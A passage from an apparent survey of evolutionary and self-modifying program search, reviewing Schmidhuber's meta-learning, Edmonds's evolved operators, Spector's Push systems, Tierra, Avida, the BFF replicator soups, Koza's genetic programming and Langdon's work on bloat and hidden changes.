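Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, proposed a more general design in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. The system could then improve its strategies for improving strategies, and so on. He drew partly on EURISKO and Haase's Cyrano.

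*Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) explains that one part of the thesis applied genetic programming to itself. Programs would evolve to solve problems, methods of genetic programming would evolve to produce better programs, and further levels would evolve better methods. The thesis also proposed a learning mechanism that could refer to and change itself. To illustrate this mechanism, Schmidhuber implemented a simple language that could extend itself and put it under pressure to become organized.

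The thesis abstract mentions an implementation only for the second approach and names no benchmark or control. In the abstract, Schmidhuber wrote that his results did not show concrete cases of self-reference, and that the available machines were clearly too weak to make such cases likely in a reasonable time. He presented the work as inspiration rather than a practical guide. His explanation may have been right, but almost any failure of a self-improving program could be blamed on weak hardware. To support it, he would have needed to show that the results improved with more computing power.

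In any program that changes its own learning method, an early change may be valuable only because it makes later changes possible, so its immediate effect is a poor guide to its value. To address this, Schmidhuber built systems from 1994 that could modify the way they modified themselves, and that justified their changes by statistical evidence that rewards came faster afterward. He reported that this worked well in challenging experiments, at a time when computing cost about 100,000 times as much as in 2020.

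His Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, sets a stricter condition. It may rewrite any part of its code, but only after it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. The proof must also show that the machine would not do better by searching longer for a different rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber argued that it cannot get stuck at a local optimum. This would answer Finney's first concern in principle, but in practice many useful changes may be impossible to prove useful, or the proofs may take far too long to find.

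### Evolving the variation operators

Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University tested a limited version of the idea in the late 1990s. In ordinary genetic programming, a person writes the crossover and mutation procedures. In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds turned these procedures into small programs that evolved alongside the programs that solved the problem.

Each operator received two parent programs with a randomly chosen point marked in each. Its instructions could move a marked point up or down the program's structure, cut out a piece, or replace one piece with another. One of Edmonds's examples inserts a copy of a whole program at a marked point inside that program, so that A(1, 2) becomes A(1, A(1, 2)). He scored an operator by the average change in fitness it produced in the programs it worked on.

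The first trials failed because the operators made the programs too much alike. He discovered this by applying 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 random programs. Average fitness rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and a search that loses variety in this way soon has few different programs left to combine.

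Operators equivalent to standard crossover scored badly on Edmonds's measure, lowering the fitness of programs by about 2 percent on average. But they preserved variety, and he suggested that an occasional much better program might matter more than the short-term average. If a search that evolves its own operators scores them by immediate average gain, it may discard the ones that would help it most in the long run.

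Edmonds fixed the problem largely by hand. He removed the instructions that reduced variety the most and sharply lowered the scores of operators that merely copied a program. Without that penalty, copying would have taken over, because most operators that changed anything made the programs worse. He also limited program size and strengthened selection, so small differences in score had a larger effect.

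Edmonds then compared the method with standard genetic programming on the 4-parity problem. A program receives four true-or-false inputs and must determine whether an even number of them are true, using only AND, OR and NOT. There are 16 combinations of inputs, and a program's score was the number it got right, minus a small penalty for its depth. He ran each method six times and gave detailed figures for the best run of each, which he described as typical.

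| Best run | Standard genetic programming | Evolved operators |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programs in the population | 600 | 600 |
| Evolving operators | none | 200 |
| Generations to a perfect solution | 93 | 36 |
| Evaluations, including operators | 55,800 | 28,800 |
| Running time on the same workstation | 2,380 minutes | 1,050 minutes |

Evolving the operators cut the running time by more than half compared with standard genetic programming, even counting the time spent testing the operators. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one problem and a few runs. The two methods also used different selection rules, because standard genetic programming did worse with the rule Edmonds chose for the new method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolving the operators. A frozen-improver test would have used the same selection rule and the same kind of operators, but stopped the operators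 from changing.

The evolved operators may have helped largely by making programs larger. The parity problem has many more good solutions among large programs than among small ones, and Edmonds observed that the operators quickly increased the programs' depth. In a separate run with a maximum depth of 14 levels, the programs reached the limit after about 40 generations and the method stopped being effective. An operator that makes programs grow is of little further use once they are large enough. Larger programs also take longer to test, so the successful runs slowed down over time.

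The design was also limited because ten fixed operators, nine that cut and grafted code and one that copied it, produced all the new operators. Better operators therefore helped produce better programs, but they were never used to produce new operators. Edmonds proposed a version in which a population of operators would act on itself, but doubted that the operators best at improving programs would also be best at improving operators. He also thought that much of genetic programming's power came from needing so little computation that it could test large populations. An elaborate improver has to find enough extra improvements to make up for the candidates that the search no longer has time to test.

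### Programs that build their own offspring

Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, let the code that alters programs also alter itself, which Edmonds had not done. In what he called autoconstructive evolution, every program contains both a way to solve the problem and a way to make its own children. The children inherit an altered version of the code that made them, so a change in how one generation reproduces can affect how the next generation changes.

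Spector designed a programming language called Push for this kind of work. It has a very simple grammar and keeps each type of data in a separate stack, a store in which the last item added is the first one removed. Evolving programs can therefore build and rewrite other programs without following complicated rules about how the code fits together. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language*, by Spector and Robinson, describes two systems that evolve Push programs. PushGP uses genetic programming, while Pushpop evolves its own evolutionary mechanisms along with the solutions.

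Spector tried this because people didn't know how best to make new programs from old ones. In his slides for *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (Spector, 2010), which also covered a newer system called AutoPush, he wrote that researchers had "very little clue" how best to do this in standard genetic programming, and none at all for richer kinds of program. Natural methods of reproduction had evolved, and he hoped that artificial ones could too. He also hoped that the resulting systems might be more powerful than anything people could write by hand.

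The results came slowly. Looking back on about 15 years of work, Spector (2017) described autoconstructive evolution as like genetic programming, "but harder and less successful", though perhaps with greater potential. AutoDoG, a 2016 version, could sometimes solve significant problems, which earlier versions had not done. Its method of choosing parents preserved the population's diversity, whereas Edmonds had found that his operators destroyed it.

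Autoconstruction is harder than ordinary genetic programming, in which the reproduction method is reliable because a person wrote it and the search cannot break it. In autoconstruction, a program can solve the problem well but produce useless children, in which case its line dies out. It can also copy itself exactly, which preserves its score but explores nothing. The benefits of a good reproduction method appear only in later generations, so the search gets a slow and noisy signal about which methods work. Schmidhuber had faced the same difficulty with early changes that proved useful only later.

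AutoDoG's successes show that programs can solve some hard problems while evolving their own methods of reproduction. But overall, Spector concluded that standard genetic programming still did better. Being able to change the improver had not yet helped enough to justify the effort of searching for good changes to it.

### Olsson's claim of endless improvement

Roland Olsson, a computer scientist in Norway, was far more optimistic. He had developed ADATE (Automatic Design of Algorithms Through Evolution), which evolves small programs in a functional programming language. In October 2001 he wrote on the technology site Slashdot that there was a "relatively easy way" to build systems that "improve themselves practically ad infinitum". His post, *Self-Improving Systems* (Olsson, 2001), linked to a description of the method but reported no experiment. To support this claim, he would have needed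 to show at least a series of rounds of self-improvement in which the gains did not fade.

One reader complained that the linked description amounted to two notes on a page and said the task was much harder than it looked. Another pointed out that the description lacked a fitness function, which is often the hardest part to write.

A third reader suggested evolving the fitness function as well, so that it would score correct data highest, random data lowest, and partly damaged data in between. He guessed that this would only double the running time. The method might work when a programmer already has plenty of correct answers to damage, but nobody can give a self-improving program examples of the better improver it is supposed to find. The program can only test each new improver by measuring how much improvement follows, which is slow and, as Edmonds found, can be misleading when the trial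 is short.

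## Self-replicating programs: Tierra, Avida and later experiments

A search can do without a fitness function if its programs copy themselves. Copying errors supply the variation, and because the programs share a limited memory, those that copy faster or survive longer become more common. The code that makes the offspring can also evolve, as in Spector's autoconstructive evolution.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, built Tierra, the best-known system of this kind. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer whose memory, which he called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. He started each run with one hand-written program, the ancestor, which had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself there one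 instruction at a time and set the copy running.

The soup was nearly full after about 400,000 executed instructions. From then on, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room, usually starting with the oldest and those that caused the most errors. Tierra flipped a random bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and occasionally flipped bits elsewhere in the soup.

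Each program could write only in its own memory, but it could run its neighbors' code. This allowed programs that Ray called parasites to evolve, which is Tierra's most famous result. One flipped bit could make the marker for the copying routine look like the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but when they searched for a copying routine, they often found a neighbor's and ran it.

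Other programs adapted to the parasites. Some programs with 79 instructions resisted them, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took control of any parasite that used their copying routine and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs could reproduce only by cooperating with similar neighbors, and 27-instruction cheaters exploited this cooperation. Ray had not designed any of these strategies. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which his development laptop could run in less than an hour.

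Tierra also produced programs that copied themselves faster. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The speedup came largely from removing code, and a program can only become so short before it stops working. Within that limit, the process looks like a self-improvement loop, because faster copying produces more offspring to test in the same time.

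Programs shrank because Ray gave them all equal turns on the processor, which favored short ones. When he made the turns proportional to length, programs stayed around 80 instructions long while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more, then jumped to between 400 and 800. Two populations later died out, probably because their programs had become so long that few could copy themselves without a harmful error.

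The longer programs were not more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how much of each program's code affected its behavior toward other programs. Over a run of 6 billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions. The ancestor contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, but a 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions contained only about 34. Most of the later program's code could apparently change without affecting how it behaved toward others.

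Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* (2000) that Tierra always ended in "permanent evolutionary stasis" after a long period of rich adaptation. By then he had built Network Tierra, which ran in the background on many computers, so the available processor time varied with place and time of day. He hoped to reproduce the transition from single-celled to multicellular life.

Each starting program ran ten threads, or sets of instructions that run at the same time. Two threads copied the program, and the other eight compared conditions on different machines to decide where to send the offspring. Ray counted these as two "cell types". As the programs evolved, the comparison work split between two groups of threads, making three cell types. Ray thought this was the first sign of the growth in complexity he wanted. Standish called the project's success mixed, because the programs had kept their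 multicellular form under mutation but had not achieved that growth in complexity.

Ray's caution is also relevant to the fear of a runaway program. He kept evolution inside a simulated computer partly because self-copying programs in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. The machine running Tierra handled the simulated programs only as data.

### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

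Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, lets researchers reward programs for useful calculations. The programs still copy themselves, but one that solves a task gets more processor time and can reproduce faster. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves.

The ability was a logic function called EQU. To perform it, a program must read two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, as well as instructions that move data. The shortest EQU program the team could write by hand had 19 instructions.

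Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic function. In the main experiment, the team rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions with extra processor time. The easiest doubled a program's time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. In other runs, the team removed some of the rewards.

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
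|---|---:|---:|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested an average of about 21 million programs each, compared with 12 million in the main experiment. Together they tested about a billion. Evolution needed rewards for intermediate steps, but no particular step was essential. The team tried all 36 ways of removing one or two of the rewards for simpler tasks, and at least one population evolved EQU in every case.

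One population shows why the simpler functions helped. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the task. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so most of the code for EQU had evolved before EQU itself brought any benefit.

Just before EQU appeared in this population, a mutation disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. Evolution had found a change that was harmful until another one followed, although Yudkowsky had argued that it has difficulty finding changes that help together but do harm apart. The same thing happened in three of the 23 successful populations.

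Lenski and colleagues ran these experiments on a cluster of 64 Pentium III processors, so modest compute was enough to evolve a complex function when the rewards were suitable. But they had chosen a series of tasks that led toward EQU and knew how to check every answer. A search meant to improve itself has no such series of tasks, and an incomplete version of a better search method may be useless.

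### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues investigated whether such a program could arise from random code. They started with a soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has ten commands that move pointers, change or copy bytes, and repeat sections of code. Most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing.

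In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the combined program for a limited time and then separated the two halves. Code and data shared the same memory, so programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers set no task and gave no rewards.

Self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Replicators present at the start were rarely the cause, since only three takeovers occurred in a separate set of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs. With no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings, replicators took over in about half the runs. The team concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

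The choice of language made a large difference. In one version of Forth, an older programming language, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs, partly because a single byte could copy itself. Another version, with one long memory instead of separate programs, usually produced good replicators in about a minute on eight threads. But the team saw none in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes. They also saw none in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator.

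Members of the same Google team later revised the explanation for BFF. The original experiment could detect replicators only after they had taken over the soup. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that could identify a single replicator, and compared the soup with simple random sampling.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---:|
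| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can move a pointer from the start of one 64-byte program to the start of the next. With that bit of human knowledge, random sampling found replicators much faster than the soup did, and its hit rate was about 300 times as high as when all byte values were equally likely. Programs still had to interact for a replicator to spread, but interaction was not an especially good way to find one. Similarly, in Lenat's work with heuristics, a person's choice of representation made useful programs much easier to find.

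In a second follow-up, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues at Google rewarded programs for calculating polynomials. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and divided them among 32 groups, each with a different polynomial. A correct answer raised a program's chance of interacting with another program, but the program still had to copy itself.

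The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for solving tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. More compact replicators then took over. They used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and the rest could evolve to solve polynomials. Compact replicators also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly.

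This is more like a self-improvement loop than Tierra's shrinking programs, because a better method of reproduction made new abilities possible. But the compact copiers depended on a powerful instruction that the chip's designers had provided. When the researchers removed it and closely related instructions, a more complicated loop evolved that copied one byte at a time, but it took much longer to spread. Neither case produced a series of accelerating improvements.

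Cicala and colleagues also found that populations working in isolation on one difficult polynomial failed, even when the researchers rewarded gradual progress. Solutions to difficult problems emerged reliably only when programs occasionally interacted with programs from other groups. Code from easier tasks could then spread to harder ones, where it was a more useful intermediate step than poor solutions to the same problem.

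### Why novelty runs out

Perhaps these systems stop producing anything new because they are too small. Biological evolution has used far more computation than any of them. Standish suggested that real complexity might need much longer to build up in the unused parts of programs. He also warned that Earth's history may be misleading, since intelligent observers can exist only where complexity has grown. If such growth is rare, one very long run might still fail, and researchers would need to try many starting conditions.

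Ray wanted more memory and processing power for Network Tierra, but wrote that simply enlarging the original experiment would "certainly not" end the stasis. His evidence did not justify that certainty, because he reported no test in which he greatly enlarged Tierra and changed nothing else. Standish's long run shows that extra time did not help in a typical soup, but not what would happen in a much larger one.

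Alternatively, the programs may have little left to gain in a simple environment once they copy themselves efficiently and deal with their neighbors. Standish favored this explanation and noted that complexity had increased in Avida when researchers added tasks. Other evolving programs can also create new challenges, as Tierra's parasites did. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* argues that such mutual adaptation promotes complexity.

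Of the proposed causes, the environment has the best experimental support, because Lenski and colleagues changed only the rewards and got very different results. But a list of tasks eventually runs out. To continue without human help, a system would have to generate new problems that are neither too easy nor too hard and that reward useful abilities.

The code may also be unsuitable for evolution. Ray thought ordinary machine code was too brittle because almost any change would break a program, so he gave Tierra only 32 instructions and had programs find each other's code by matching patterns instead of exact addresses. The later Z80 experiments show that real machine code can support some evolution, at least in very short programs. SUBLEQ shows that a language can be capable of any computation and still make replicators too rare to find.

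Another limitation, according to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), is that programs in Tierra, Avida and similar systems generally do not form lasting partnerships like those that became new kinds of organism in biological evolution. Knierim and colleagues similarly consider it an open problem to find a good digital version of the ways living things combine genetic material.

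### Measures of open-ended evolution

"Open-ended evolution" means evolution that keeps producing new, adaptive forms with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that existing artificial-life models could not match the open-endedness of biology, and that nobody understood its causes well enough to engineer it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still described most artificial systems as reaching a plateau in complexity.

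Evolutionary activity statistics, an established measure, track how long particular components persist in a population. The MODES toolbox, a newer set of measures, tests for several signs of continuing evolution. But *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida, which makes it hard to compare different systems.

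*Computational Life* introduced a measure called high-order entropy. It is the variety of individual bytes in the soup minus the average information per byte, which the researchers estimated by compressing the soup. Random bytes score near zero because they are varied but hard to compress, while many copies of a program with varied bytes score highly because they compress easily. The measure is good at detecting a takeover by replicators, but a high score does not mean that the programs have become more capable.

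*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) measures novelty, complexity and adaptation separately, because it is unclear how closely they are related. Tierra's long programs, for example, were new but no more complex. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes that, by several measures, even the fossil record of the last 550 million years shows almost no growth in complexity after an initial jump.

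*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) formally defines a system as open-ended if, for every time t, there is a later time t′ at which its complexity C is greater, so that C(t′) > C(t). Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on the choice of C. If C is just the number of digits in a number, a program that counts upward forever is open-ended. The definition also sets no minimum speed, so a system can satisfy it without taking off. Each increase in complexity could be smaller than the last and take ten times as long.

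## Koza's genetic programming and what more computing power bought

John Koza's genetic programming had no self-improvement loop, but he used broadly the same method for 15 years while his computers became about 14,000 times as fast. His results are therefore an unusually long record of what a simple evolutionary program search gains from faster computers.

### Setting up a run

Koza represented each program as a tree. The branching points are functions, such as addition, and the leaves are inputs or constants. The computer starts at the leaves and passes values up to the root, which gives the program's answer. Crossover swaps branches between two trees.

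One of Koza's early problems was to find a program for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The search could use the position in the sequence (J), the numbers 0 to 3, addition, subtraction and multiplication. It could also use a function, SRF, which looks up the program's own answer for an earlier position, or returns a default value if no such position exists. Koza gave the search much of the answer by supplying SRF, because a tree with only 11 nodes then solves the problem: SRF(J − 1, 1) + SRF(J − 2, 0).

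William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, repeated this problem with modern settings in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022). He scored each program by its total error on the first 20 numbers, and chose each parent by drawing seven programs at random and taking the best. With a population of 2,000, only 1.3 percent of runs found a solution within 50 generations, compared with about 47 percent with a population of 50,000. The larger runs tested 25 times as many programs and succeeded about 36 times as often, so each solution required fewer tests.

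Before any run, a person has to choose the functions, the inputs, the fitness function, the population size and when to stop. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, argued that choosing the functions took little expertise. To evolve lenses, for example, his team used optical designers' usual format for describing a lens system, and added no rules of thumb about good designs. But the computer still needed a simulator containing the laws of optics to score each lens. In most of the work Koza reviewed, simulators used more computer time than genetic programming itself.

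### An evolved filter

In 1996, Koza and three colleagues evolved a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high-frequency ones. Each evolving program was a set of instructions for building a circuit. It started from a very simple circuit, often a single wire, and added capacitors, inductors and connections. A simulator then tested the finished circuit.

The best circuit in the first, random generation had one working part, a capacitor that diverted some of the signal to ground. This filtered the signal slightly, enough for selection to favor the circuit. The best circuit of the run had seven sections in a row, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor in the signal's path. It met the specification and had the design that George Campbell patented in 1917.

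Koza explained why the search started so small. In a random circuit with two capacitors and two inductors, all four parts would need suitable places and compatible values, which is very unlikely. One capacitor is much easier to find, and evolution can build on it. Lenski and colleagues later found that useful intermediate steps helped evolution in Avida in the same way.

### What counted as human-competitive

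Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria:

- It was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention or would qualify for a patent today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new.
- It equals or beats an entry in a database kept by an internationally recognized panel of experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it was made.
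- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time.
- It equals or beats something that its field considered an achievement when it was first discovered.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Some of these criteria are demanding, but a result can qualify by matching something people invented long ago, like Campbell's filter. Koza's list includes a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. The criteria also don't limit human preparation, so EURISKO's tournament wins would arguably qualify.

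*Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, from about the time of Koza's 2003 book, reported 36 such results, and his 2010 review reported at least 76. In two projects, his team tried to match the function of six patented circuits and six patented lens systems, and succeeded every time. One circuit and one lens system infringed the original patents. The other ten designs were different enough to avoid infringement, and some did not resemble the human inventor's design at all.

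### Five machines

Koza compared the five computer systems his group used between 1987 and 2002. He described many of the later results in the 2003 book *Genetic Programming IV*. The last row of the table shows a further increase in computation from running the largest machine for much longer than usual.

| Computer | Period | Increase over previous row | Human-competitive results | Most advanced results |
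|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Texas Instruments Lisp workstation | 1987–1994 | – | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9× | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 22× | 12 | Many 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 7.3× | 2 | Circuits that included the physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 9.4× | 12 | Six inventions patented in 2000 or 2001 |
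| The same cluster, run for 29 days | 2002 | 9.3× | Included above | Two patentable new inventions |

Koza saw five levels of quality in these results: toy problems, results unrelated to patents, 20th-century patented inventions, 21st-century patented inventions, and new inventions. The first step up took 9 times as much computation and the second took 22 times. The third took about 69 times, because it spanned two changes of machine, and the last took about 9 times. Computation increased about 130,000-fold over the four steps, an average of 19-fold per step.

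A self-improving search would have to achieve such gains by improving its own methods instead of using more computing power. In Edmonds's best runs, evolving the variation operators made the search about 2.3 times as fast. Matching one 19-fold increase in computation would take between three and four successive improvements of that size.

Nineteen is a very rough figure, however, because Koza's levels do not measure difficulty. His team could not have copied a 2001 patent on a machine it used in 1995, so the step from 20th-century to 21st-century inventions depended partly on the date. The researchers also extended their methods and chose different problems over the years. Koza claimed only that computing power and the quality of results were "broadly correlated".

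The number of results grew much more slowly than computing power. The Pentium cluster was about 1,500 times as fast as the Transtech machine and produced six times as many human-competitive results, although many were harder to achieve. Only part of the added speed came from better chips. If computers double in power every 18 months, they become about 1,000 times as powerful in 15 years, but Koza's became about 14,000 times as fast. Much of the rest presumably came from using more processors.

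Koza expected faster computers to produce more impressive inventions, and perhaps they would. But finding a better filter did not improve the search itself, and manufacturers supplied the faster computers.

### Yampolskiy's objection

Yampolskiy (2018) argued in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He called a program non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. By this standard, he considered all the human-competitive results optimizations rather than new software. He also thought most progress had come from using more computation to search more possibilities, much as one would expect from random search.

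Yampolskiy's main example was AI Programmer, a 2017 system whose developers said it could generate complete programs with minimal guidance. It took 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi", and the program contained stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took about 6 million generations. The message was eight and a half times as long and took about 1,000 times as many generations. Yampolskiy conceded that his choice might be unfair but considered the paper representative of the field.

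He was largely right about software. Koza's team evolved circuits, lenses and controllers, and other researchers had found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops. *Going back to our roots*, a 2005 paper on computing inspired by biology, put the limit for useful applications at about 50 to 250 lines of code. A programmer could well need more than an hour to write 250 lines, so some of these programs may have met Yampolskiy's standard for difficulty, though perhaps not his conditions about human help.

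The comparison with random search is weaker, because Yampolskiy didn't compare the two methods using equal computation. The first generation in each of Koza's runs was a small random search. In the filter run, it found a circuit with one working part, and later generations extended the circuit to 14. More computation was clearly necessary, but selection determined how the search used it.

Yampolskiy also gave two explanations for the lack of evolved software. In his abstract, he attributed it to the amount of computation required, in which case enough hardware would eventually solve the problem. In his conclusion, he wrote that working programs are too scattered among the possible ones for a search to reach them by gradual improvement. If so, even a much faster computer might fail, and people would need a better representation, as Lenat did for EURISKO's heuristics.

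He found it reassuring that evolution was unlikely to produce a dangerous AI agent if it could not produce complex software. He expected advanced AI to make genetic programming useful, rather than genetic programming to produce advanced AI. His paper predates searches in which capable language models write the new candidates.

### Starting from software that works

Genetic improvement avoids part of Yampolskiy's objection by searching for better versions of existing programs. Justyna Petke, a computer scientist at University College London, describes genetic improvement and automated bug repair as active fields with an impact in industry. Koza's list of human-competitive results included work from 2009 on finding patches for faulty programs.

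Such results do not meet Yampolskiy's challenge, because he required the software to be evolved from scratch. But a self-improving program starts with its own working code, so genetic improvement models the first step of a self-improvement loop more closely than Koza's random trees do. The usual goals of genetic improvement, such as fixing a bug or making a program faster, are also easier to test than general ability. Language models can make the search more productive. In one experiment presented at the International Workshop on Genetic Improvement (2025), crossover with a language model made programs run 8.5 percent faster on average than the best versions that traditional methods found.

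### Bloat

Programs in genetic programming tend to fill up with useless code, called bloat. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, studied bloat by letting runs continue long after they had solved the problem. The programs had to calculate a function of six true-or-false inputs, using AND, OR and two related operations. Langdon could test all the input combinations because there are only 64.

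In the first run, all 500 programs had perfect scores by generation 312. The trees kept growing, though their average size sometimes fell temporarily, until one reached Langdon's limit of a million nodes after 5,355 generations. On average, only 497 instructions per program affected the answer, or about one in 2,000 in a tree of a million nodes.

The useless code protected the useful code from crossover. If one input to an AND is always false, the result is false whatever the other input is. Crossover can then rewrite the code that computes the other input, which may contain thousands of nodes, without changing the answer. During the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6 percent of children had changes only in useless code of this general kind.

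Smaller trees had less protection from crossover. About 90 percent of the children damaged by crossover had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. Selection removed the damaged children, so large trees left more descendants even though they were no better at the task. Bloat continued in runs of up to 100,000 generations, and some programs exceeded 100 million nodes, although Langdon found signs of a loose upper limit.

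Evolved programs can grow much larger than a problem requires. Langdon did ten longer Fibonacci runs of 1,000 generations each and kept one tree from the end of each run. Five of the ten trees solved the problem perfectly, and they had between 771 and 53,305 nodes, although 11 are enough.

Bloat makes programs slow to test, but programmers can avoid much of the delay. Langdon's software skipped calculations whose results could not have changed, and by the end of the Fibonacci runs it evaluated only 2.9 percent of the code. Programmers can also limit program size. In *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in theory and experiments that keeping programs small but large enough for the task, and changing several instructions at once, can help a related form of genetic programming.

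The more serious problem for self-improvement is that selection can favor code that resists change. When most changes are harmful, a program can leave more offspring if changes to it have no effect. Edmonds's copying operators and Spector's self-copying programs had a similar advantage. A search that can modify its own improver might therefore block good changes to the improver along with bad ones.

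### Changes that disappear

A change can also have no effect because later calculations hide it. Langdon tested this on the ten large Fibonacci trees. He altered the value each node produced while the program was running and checked whether the final answers changed. In one set of tests he added 1 to the value, and in another he replaced it with a random 32-bit number. Across more than 9.7 million random replacements, 99.7 percent of the answers were unchanged.

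Calculations usually discard information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so later steps that receive only the 8 cannot depend on which pair produced it. Multiplying by zero hides any change in the other number. In the Fibonacci trees, most changes disappeared at an SRF function that returned its default value whatever happened below it.

The chance that a change survives falls roughly exponentially with the number of levels, d, that it must pass through. The surviving fraction is about e^(−d/3) to e^(−d/5), depending on the tree, so only about one change in 100 still has an effect after 14 to 23 levels. Adding 1 changed at least one answer at 7.5 percent of the nodes in the smallest tree, which was 33 levels deep, but at only 0.03 percent in a tree 485 levels deep.

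This is a serious difficulty for an evolutionary search, because the fitness function cannot show whether a change with no visible effect was a step in a useful direction. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) concluded in *Dissipative Polynomials* that changes deep inside software typically stay invisible even with many test cases, so extra tests may not help much. A larger population would produce more changes, but most of those would have no visible effect either.

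Software written by people has the same property. In *Deep Imperative Mutations have Less Impact*, Langdon and Clark (2025) made random changes to the source code of gem5, a circuit simulator with about a million lines, and VIPS, an image-processing program. At least 28 percent of the altered versions of gem5 and 53 percent of the altered versions of VIPS compiled and gave the same results as the original. Most faults more than 30 nested function calls deep had no visible effect, apart from those that caused internal errors. Lenat had found that random changes to large programs usually broke them. Langdon and Clark's results suggest that many changes have no effect, which makes them safer but no more useful to a search.

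### Langdon's longest runs

Hidden changes let genetic programming run extremely fast, because a computer can stop recalculating once a change's effect has disappeared. *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (Langdon, 2022) reports the equivalent of 1.1 trillion operations per second on one 16-core computer. Koza's 1,000-node cluster had only about 350 billion processor cycles per second in total. The figures are not directly comparable, because Langdon's includes operations the computer could skip, but they suggest that one machine can now do work that once needed a large cluster. Langdon warned that hidden changes may also cause evolution to stagnate.

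With speeds like this, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas for up to a million generations. Some had more than 2 billion instructions and were about 20,000 levels deep. The populations kept finding improvements, although the depth of the formulas limited them and the mathematical problem was small. Yampolskiy's 2018 paper, by contrast, had accepted as true that no project ran evolutionary searches long-term, because their results would quickly stop improving.

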